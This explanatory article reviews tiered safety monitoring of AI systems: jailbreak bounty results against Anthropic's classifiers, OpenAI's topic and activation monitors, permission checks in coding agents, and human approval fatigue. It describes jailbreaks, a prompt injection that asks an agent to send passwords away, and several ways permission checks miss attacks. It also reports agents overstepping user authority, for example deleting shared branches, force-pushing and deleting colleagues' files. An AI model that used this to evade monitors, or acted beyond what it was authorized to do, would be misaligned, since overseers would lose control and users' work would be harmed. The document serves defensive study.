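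On the same data, a cascade that ran the probe first outperformed the second-stage classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller on live traffic, where the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges and the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

### What paid attackers found

Anthropic tests these systems by paying people to break them. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many steps.

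In the tests of the newer systems, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a top reward of between $25,000 and $35,000. A language model compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the eight questions scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

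| System | Cost (first design = 100) | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

The large drop in compute is easy to explain, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it may seem. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But when the researchers rebuilt the first design for this study, its rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The final system's rate comes from a month-long trial and the others from the first week after launch, so small differences between them may mean little.

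The evidence on security is weaker because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first design, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk vulnerabilities in their 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. This comparison may understate their advantage, because testers of the last two systems had sample questions and grading guides, which improved their attacks. The data don't show that adding tiers made the system either safer or easier to break.

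Testers found four jailbreaks that got past the first design on all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty program did, with automated tools and considerable effort. Testers in the program also found none for the final system in about 1,700 hours. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the program also missed what the outside experts found in the two-stage system.

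A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had flagged an answer. Anthropic's researchers found more bugs like this while testing the newer systems, and recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifiers.

### OpenAI's screen asks about the topic

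OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology, not whether it shows signs of misuse. If it is about biology, a slower reasoning model matches the content to a category in a list of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The system covers users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

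The list separates help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as optimizing an attack, from work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It also separates detailed laboratory help from general explanations. A model that reasons step by step about such fine distinctions is expensive to run. According to OpenAI's technical report *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, one publicly available monitor of this type can be slow and need a lot of computation. A topic classifier therefore screens conversations first, so that the reasoning model doesn't run on unrelated ones, such as those about recipes or homework essays.

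OpenAI tested the two stages separately for an earlier product that used the same monitors. Precision in this table is the share of a monitor's flags that were correct.

| Stage | What it has to recognize | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's low precision does little harm. About a quarter of the conversations it escalates aren't about biology, but each leads only to an unnecessary review. The reasoning monitor's errors matter more because its flags can block an answer. More than a third of its flags were wrong in this test, and OpenAI acknowledges that its preference for high recall will sometimes block safe uses.

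The reasoning monitor's figures come from deliberately hard cases, though, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Its recall on ordinary attempts may be higher. Its precision in live use could be higher or lower, depending on how rare real threats are.

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the whole system's recall. The topic classifier's 96% recall is for all biology conversations, and it might do better or worse on the few that are dangerous.

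OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the two stages together, in a later version that also covers cybersecurity. The test again used difficult cases that experts had checked.

| | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If all three figures describe the same cases, checking both the prompt and the answer helps noticeably in biology. In cybersecurity, it adds less than one percentage point to checking the answer alone, so the monitor must miss mostly the same cases both times.

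### Pausing an answer partway through

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began to use activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations as probes do. OpenAI trains them separately for each model and uses them on the two larger models in the family, for higher-risk uses. They work in three steps:

1. The classifier watches the activations while the model writes its answer.
2. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user, and a separate check examines the content.
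3. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the text starts flowing again.

A false alarm therefore makes the user wait briefly. This is Anthropic's principle of escalating instead of refusing, with the added precaution that the user receives nothing more until the second check is done.

OpenAI uses activation classifiers for the topic screen too, alongside the older topic classifiers. If any of them flags a conversation, the reasoning monitor examines it. This raises recall, since a dangerous conversation has to get past all of them, but it also sends more harmless conversations to the reasoning monitor.

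OpenAI says the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on its largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but also interfere with some legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model at first solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83% when blocking was switched off. After OpenAI strengthened the system, it solved none. Human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute were harder to stop. They found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy,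 the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same arrangement of topic classifiers, reasoning monitor and activation classifiers, which runs alongside separate monitoring for misaligned behavior by the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts rated as higher risk, and that the monitors use more context when checking them. These accounts have a higher probability of harm, so by the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile, they justify checks that use more resources.

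SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the protected Astra model on biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures reflect the monitors as well as the model's own refusals.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides better evidence of what the monitors contribute. In a test about evading biological screening, an early variant of the next model rarely refused when its separate classifiers were off. Every variant with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, even before OpenAI heard of the problem and corrected the model. The classifiers had apparently been compensating for a fault in the model's training.

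### Suspicious content or a dangerous topic?

Anthropic's screen escalates exchanges that look like attempts at misuse, which is escalation by suspicion. OpenAI's topic screen escalates conversations whose subject could be dangerous, a rough form of escalation by stakes. Chess programs similarly search unpromising captures and checks more deeply than other moves.

A conversation's topic is easier to recognize than the user's intention. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can pose as a vaccine researcher, and a screen for suspicious intent may miss the deception. A topic screen will still escalate the conversation, because vaccine research is also biology. An attacker therefore has to hide the topic from one of OpenAI's stages and the purpose from the other to get past both. In Anthropic's system, both stages assess whether the exchange is harmful and were trained on much the same examples,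 so a disguise that works on one is more likely to work on the other. Using a probe for one stage reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A topic screen can't be very selective. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about biology and one in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon. Even a perfect topic screen would send the reviewer about 2,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, while a perfect screen for suspicion would send none. Real screens for suspicion are far from perfect, and Anthropic's escalates 5.5% of traffic, so a topic screen need not send the reviewer more conversations when the topic is rare. It probably will in cybersecurity, since a large share of what people ask AI models to do is programming, and much ordinary programming touches on security.

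OpenAI's topic screen also gives its reasoning monitor almost no help in telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, because knowing that a conversation is about biology barely indicates whether it is harmful. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, produces a score that improves the final decision.

The published results don't show which trigger is better, because the companies use different measures and their monitors cover different harms. Anthropic counts successful attacks per attempt and refusals in live traffic, while OpenAI measures recall on difficult examples. The two designs have become more similar, as OpenAI has used both kinds of screen since GPT-5.6. It runs topic classifiers on every conversation and, where the risk is higher, activation classifiers that respond to signs of harm.

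## How does a coding agent's permission check decide which actions need thought?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decides mostly by the type of action. It can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For nearly everything else, a language model gives a one-word verdict and writes out its reasoning only if that verdict is to block. This two-step check is the closest existing match to a chess player's quick judgment followed by calculation. The written reasoning removes almost all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the quick verdict would have blocked. Anthropic released this system, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August.

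### From file reads to written reasoning

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company that the system is meant to prevent. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

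In a session like that one, auto mode works in four steps:

1. The agent reads files and searches the code. These actions can't change anything, so they run at once.
2. The agent edits files inside the project folder. These edits also run at once, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can inspect and undo the changes.
3. The agent issues the delete command. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project go to a screen, a language model that answers only yes or no to blocking. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
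4. The screen flags the command, so the same model acts as reviewer and judges it again, this time reasoning in writing first. If the verdict is still to block, the command doesn't run.

The reviewer receives the same text as the screen except for the final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the screen. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

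The model that checks permissions is instructed to judge an action by what it does, however the agent packages it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model judges the script's contents. The user can override only some of the rules. According to a configuration guide from Anthropic, the built-in rule against sending private data outside applies whatever the user says. The rule against force-pushing, which overwrites the code's shared history, doesn't apply if the user asked for exactly that. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

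### Why the check ignores the agent's explanations

The screen and the reviewer read the user's messages, the user's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a branch was definitely its own. Such a claim could do harm even if it was an honest mistake.

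Claude Code also withholds tool results from the check, because they can contain prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in a file or web page. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The check never receives the file, so the file can't influence it. It does receive the user's messages, which contain no request to send the passwords there. A separate monitor scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

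The drawback is that the check sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up.

Anthropic tested the check with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on dangerous actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

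### What each stage catches

Anthropic tested the stages on ordinary tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions, and synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

| | Screen alone | Screen, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
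| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reviewer blocked 40 of the roughly 850 ordinary actions that the screen flagged, so it cleared 95% of the harmless actions it received. But it also cleared some dangerous ones. Of all the overeager actions, the screen caught 93.4%, and 83% were still blocked after review, so the reviewer cleared about a ninth of the overeager actions that reached it.

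We would expect a second stage to cause some loss, but the size of that loss is very uncertain. The 17% miss rate comes from only nine of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The figure of a ninth rests on five or six actions, so the true share could be anywhere from one in twenty to one in four. The synthetic leaks give a more precise estimate, but for an easier task. The reviewer cleared 39 of the 982 leak attempts that the screen had flagged, or 4%.

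Results on the 52 cases may also overstate how well the system works. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the screen.

Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is overeager. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. That is worthwhile if the extra action does less damage than 810 needless blocks, each of which usually makes the agent retry once, but not if it erases a database that customers depend on. For the most destructive commands, a company might do better to block whatever the screen flags without using the reviewer, or to ask the user.

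### Can more reasoning make a monitor worse?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the model treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

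The screen misses less than the stage that reasons, but Anthropic's figures can't establish that this is because reasoning gives a model room to find excuses. Only the screen is told to err on the side of blocking, and that alone could explain the difference.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same classifiers with and without written reasoning and comparing recall at the same false positive rate. Reasoning improved the overall accuracy of a small model trained to detect unsafe text. But at a 1% false positive rate, reasoning lowered the model's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

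This happened because reasoning made the model overconfident, pushing its scores toward 0 or 1 even when it was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. When wrong answers get scores as extreme as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. Reasoning did better when more false positives were acceptable, and combining the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of each. Anthropic's monitors for chat models already combine the scores of their two stages, whereas in auto mode the reviewer's decision overrides the screen's.

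*Reasoning's Razor* tested fairly small models from 2025 and earlier, so the effect may be weaker in the models that companies use now. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar result when models themselves decide whether to refuse a request. Thinking mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Three of the models it discusses became too compliant and a fourth moved the other way, but none consistently reduced both kinds of error.

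### What happens after a block

The session continues after a block. The agent learns that the action was refused, usually with the name of the rule it broke, and has instructions to look for a safer route and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Unattended runs, which have no user to ask, originally ended at that point, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action.

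At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to get 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but an agent whose command is refused tends to try something similar, so one false block can lead to another. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems.

Retries also give a misguided agent more chances. If the check missed 17% of overeager actions and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, so the check will often give the same result and the true figure is probably lower. It could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal how to phrase the next attempt.

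The number of blocks is a poor measure of how many were justified. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions with around 26 actions would include a block even if no agent ever did anything dangerous.

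### Giving the check more context

In mid-2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It sent Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now looks for such work and includes what it finds in the check's input. The input also includes whether code is about to go to a public or private repository. Claude Code gathers these facts itself, so they restore some of the missing context without including the agent's arguments.

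*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but these included attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12 in 100, the new one would miss about eight, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

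Apollo designed the attacks to get past the check, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary use. The percentages also can't be compared with the 17% for overeager actions, where the difficulty was judging consent.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, released in April 2026, uses the sandbox described earlier as its first tier, instead of a quick screen by a model. A separate agent reviews any request to reach outside the sandbox. At launch, that agent was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. Because every request gets some reasoning, this uses more compute per reviewed action than auto mode, but no hasty first check can let a harmful request through.

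The reviewer also reads more than Anthropic's check does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the user's messages, the progress updates the agent shows the user, and the agent's tool calls and their outputs. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is left out. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does, so it could find out who owns a branch where Anthropic's check would have to guess. But reading more exposes it to hostile text in tool outputs and to the agent's own account of events.

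That exposure did little harm in OpenAI's tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when attempts to delete or tamper with data are included, although the researchers considered many of those misses too minor to block. In their tests, more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and at working out what the user wanted.

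After a refusal, Codex found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. The system interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one refused action for one retry, but the retry still goes through the reviewer. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, since a well-placed sandbox boundary works better than a reviewer that keeps approving them.

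The only direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired. Out of 720 attempted prompt injections, none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about which check is better, because only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks switched off, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review. OpenAI had also released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

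### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

Both designs have trouble with vague requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old experiment files. In one task, the user was entitled to delete only their own files but didn't say so. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check approved it.

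The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state its limits, and resubmitted the same actions.

| | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
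| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each check judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent produced only 24 actions that went too far. The verdicts also vary between runs. Claude Code's check missed 13 of those 24 actions the first time and 16 the second time.

Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so reasoning could not have recovered those rules. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses to one in 24, but only because it declined to give a verdict at the reasoning stage, which the product treats as a block. Extra information about the files and their owners helped only once the limits were stated. It then cut misses from 9% to 1% in a test across several models. For example, the fact that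 a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the check has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

These improvements are a best case, since the added sentences came from the answer key. But stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted anything outside them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior rose from zero to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of what the user allowed.

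A permission check should prompt the user when it is unclear what they allow, and Anthropic's current rules tend toward this approach. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An instruction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but it can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation.

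### Sorting by type of action

Auto mode's first two steps take almost no computation. They depend only on the kind of action and the folder it touches, so users can predict them, but they ignore context. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, which the model never checked. The system as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the 160 actions that the model did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks were unlike ordinary use, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

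The gap was widest when agents had to clean up old files. When the expected command wasn't available, they edited the project's own records to get the same result, and the permission check allowed 92.9% of the harmful actions. The rule for project edits is based on the assumption that an edit does no harm until somebody runs or publishes it. That is usually true of program code, but these edits did harm as soon as they were made.

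Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of when a check should step in. Blocking risky edits as soon as the agent makes them stops a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the code runs leaves fewer chances to catch them. Anthropic's check mostly waits, so an agent can write a script that would send a password to a stranger, and the check steps in when the agent tries to commit, publish or run it. Edits to a list of protected files are an exception and go to the model immediately.

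Users' own rules can open similar gaps. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. A narrow rule can still let through a destructive option that its author didn't think of. A setting sends every shell command to the model instead, which adds a short wait to each one.

Sorting actions by type works better when the type shows how much is at stake. The users Vorwerck interviewed had added such rules themselves. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban commands that delete whole folders. A rule about emails needs no context, because nearly every email reaches somebody and can't be recalled. But a shell command might list a folder or erase it, and its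 type doesn't show which.

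## What happens when the last tier is a person?

People are bad at spotting a rare dangerous action among many harmless ones. Tiered monitoring can help, because a good screen gives the reviewer fewer cases to read, and a larger share of them are actually dangerous. A screen with too many false alarms loses both benefits. The best evidence comes from a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings when an AI system chose which scans needed a second reader.

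### Approving everything

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests and attributes this partly to habit. People who face too many requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

The approval rate doesn't prove this, since an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

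Something similar happens when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same. The reviewers may have become habituated, or they may have correctly learned that the agents' code was usually good.

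### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested whether people check these requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

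The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or 5%. Requiring these testers' approval for everything auto mode let through would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, but it would also have brought back all the interruptions.

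Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through requests quickly also reach 50 sooner, so the testers who got that far may have differed from the others from the start.

The testers in the study were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so a developer with a live customer database would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, shortly before making it the default. The test used "clearly dangerous" commands, the kind that an automated check handles best, and it didn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have stopped. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the 13.6% may not apply to other settings.

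Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

People did better in a smaller randomized experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Under two of the permission systems it compared, participants approved 40% and 46% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. A third group wrote permission rules in advance and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. Participants in the first two groups each faced seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers faced one. This may partly explain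 the better results, since people are generally better at finding things that turn up often, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Why people miss what is rare

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in artificial baggage scans. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of disease.

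People who rarely see a target change how they search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that may shift: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. They may also stop looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting thoughts.

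Training does not protect people from the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the scans over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one session, knowing it was an experiment.

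The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the session, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The two conditions differed in more than rarity, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, but radiologists would presumably try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

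The effect depends partly on whether people get feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had about 100 people search for a letter and told them after each attempt whether they were right. They missed more targets when targets were rare. A second group got no feedback, and rarity didn't reliably increase their misses, but it did lead them to raise more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern with images of skin lesions.

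Developers who approve an agent's commands see command after command run without trouble, a kind of feedback that could teach them to expect no danger. The effect could be weaker for someone who reads transcripts after the fact, because they may never learn whether a decision was right. That isn't a safe assumption, though, since the radiologists in normal practice rarely got immediate feedback either.

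### How a screen changes what the reviewer sees

A screen counters the prevalence effect by removing harmless cases faster than harmful ones. The size of the change depends on the ratio of its recall to its false positive rate:

odds that an escalated case is harmful = odds before screening × recall / false positive rate

In the earlier example of a million actions, the screen multiplied the odds by 45, which raised the share of harmful actions from one in 10,000 to about one in 220 among the actions it flagged. A person reviewing those flags would still rarely see a harmful action. The strong monitor's flags would be more useful to review if the two monitors erred independently, since 30% of them would be real. If the monitors' errors overlapped as much as possible, under 1% would be real, and the person would again rarely see a harmful action.

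Figures from Evans and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much this helps. Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful, and a person catches 88% of harmful cases when half of the cases they see are harmful, but 70% when 1% or fewer are. The person reads either every case or only the cases that a screen with 90% recall escalates.

| What the person reads | Share that is harmful | Harmful cases caught overall |
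|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 70% |
| Cases from a screen with 0.09% false positives | 50% | 79% |
| Cases from a screen with 9% false positives | 1% | 63% |

With the precise screen, the cascade catches more harmful cases than the person would alone, even though the screen misses a tenth of them. With the imprecise screen, the person is no more alert than when reading everything, and the screen still misses a tenth of the harmful cases, so the cascade catches fewer than the person would alone, although it takes far less work.

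Few screens have a false positive rate as low as 0.09%, so a person usually needs a machine reviewer to check the flagged actions first. In auto mode, if one action in a thousand is overeager, as in the earlier illustration, about 1% of the actions the fast screen flags are overeager. Among those still flagged after the second stage, which reasons in writing, the share is about 17%. For every 10,000 actions, a person would have about 48 to read instead of 860.

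A reviewer can miss rare kinds of case even when many of the cases in the queue are real. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer whose queue is full of real cases of careless file deletion might overlook the one case of deliberate sabotage.

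### A randomized trial of tiered review

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested tiered review on 105,934 women between 2021 and 2022. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to this standard procedure. For the other half, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

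| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women without cancer called back | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial did not measure how long the readings took.

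Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, shown in the last two rows. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, but doesn't establish that it was better.

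The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference of 11. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening, or in some cases never. Earlier detection may still help those women. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the least dangerous kind of early cancer.

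*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the AI system sorted the scans of the first 80,000 women.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers detected | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The scans that two radiologists read therefore contained 85% of the cancers detected. Cancer was about 12 times as common in those scans as in the full set.

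Lång and colleagues also tried to use the prevalence effect to their advantage by showing radiologists each scan's risk score as they read it. They hoped that a high score would make radiologists more willing to call a finding suspicious, and that a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The system as a whole worked, and the results are consistent with this hope, but the trial did not test the effect of the scores separately. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more, and those marks alone could have helped radiologists find more cancers.

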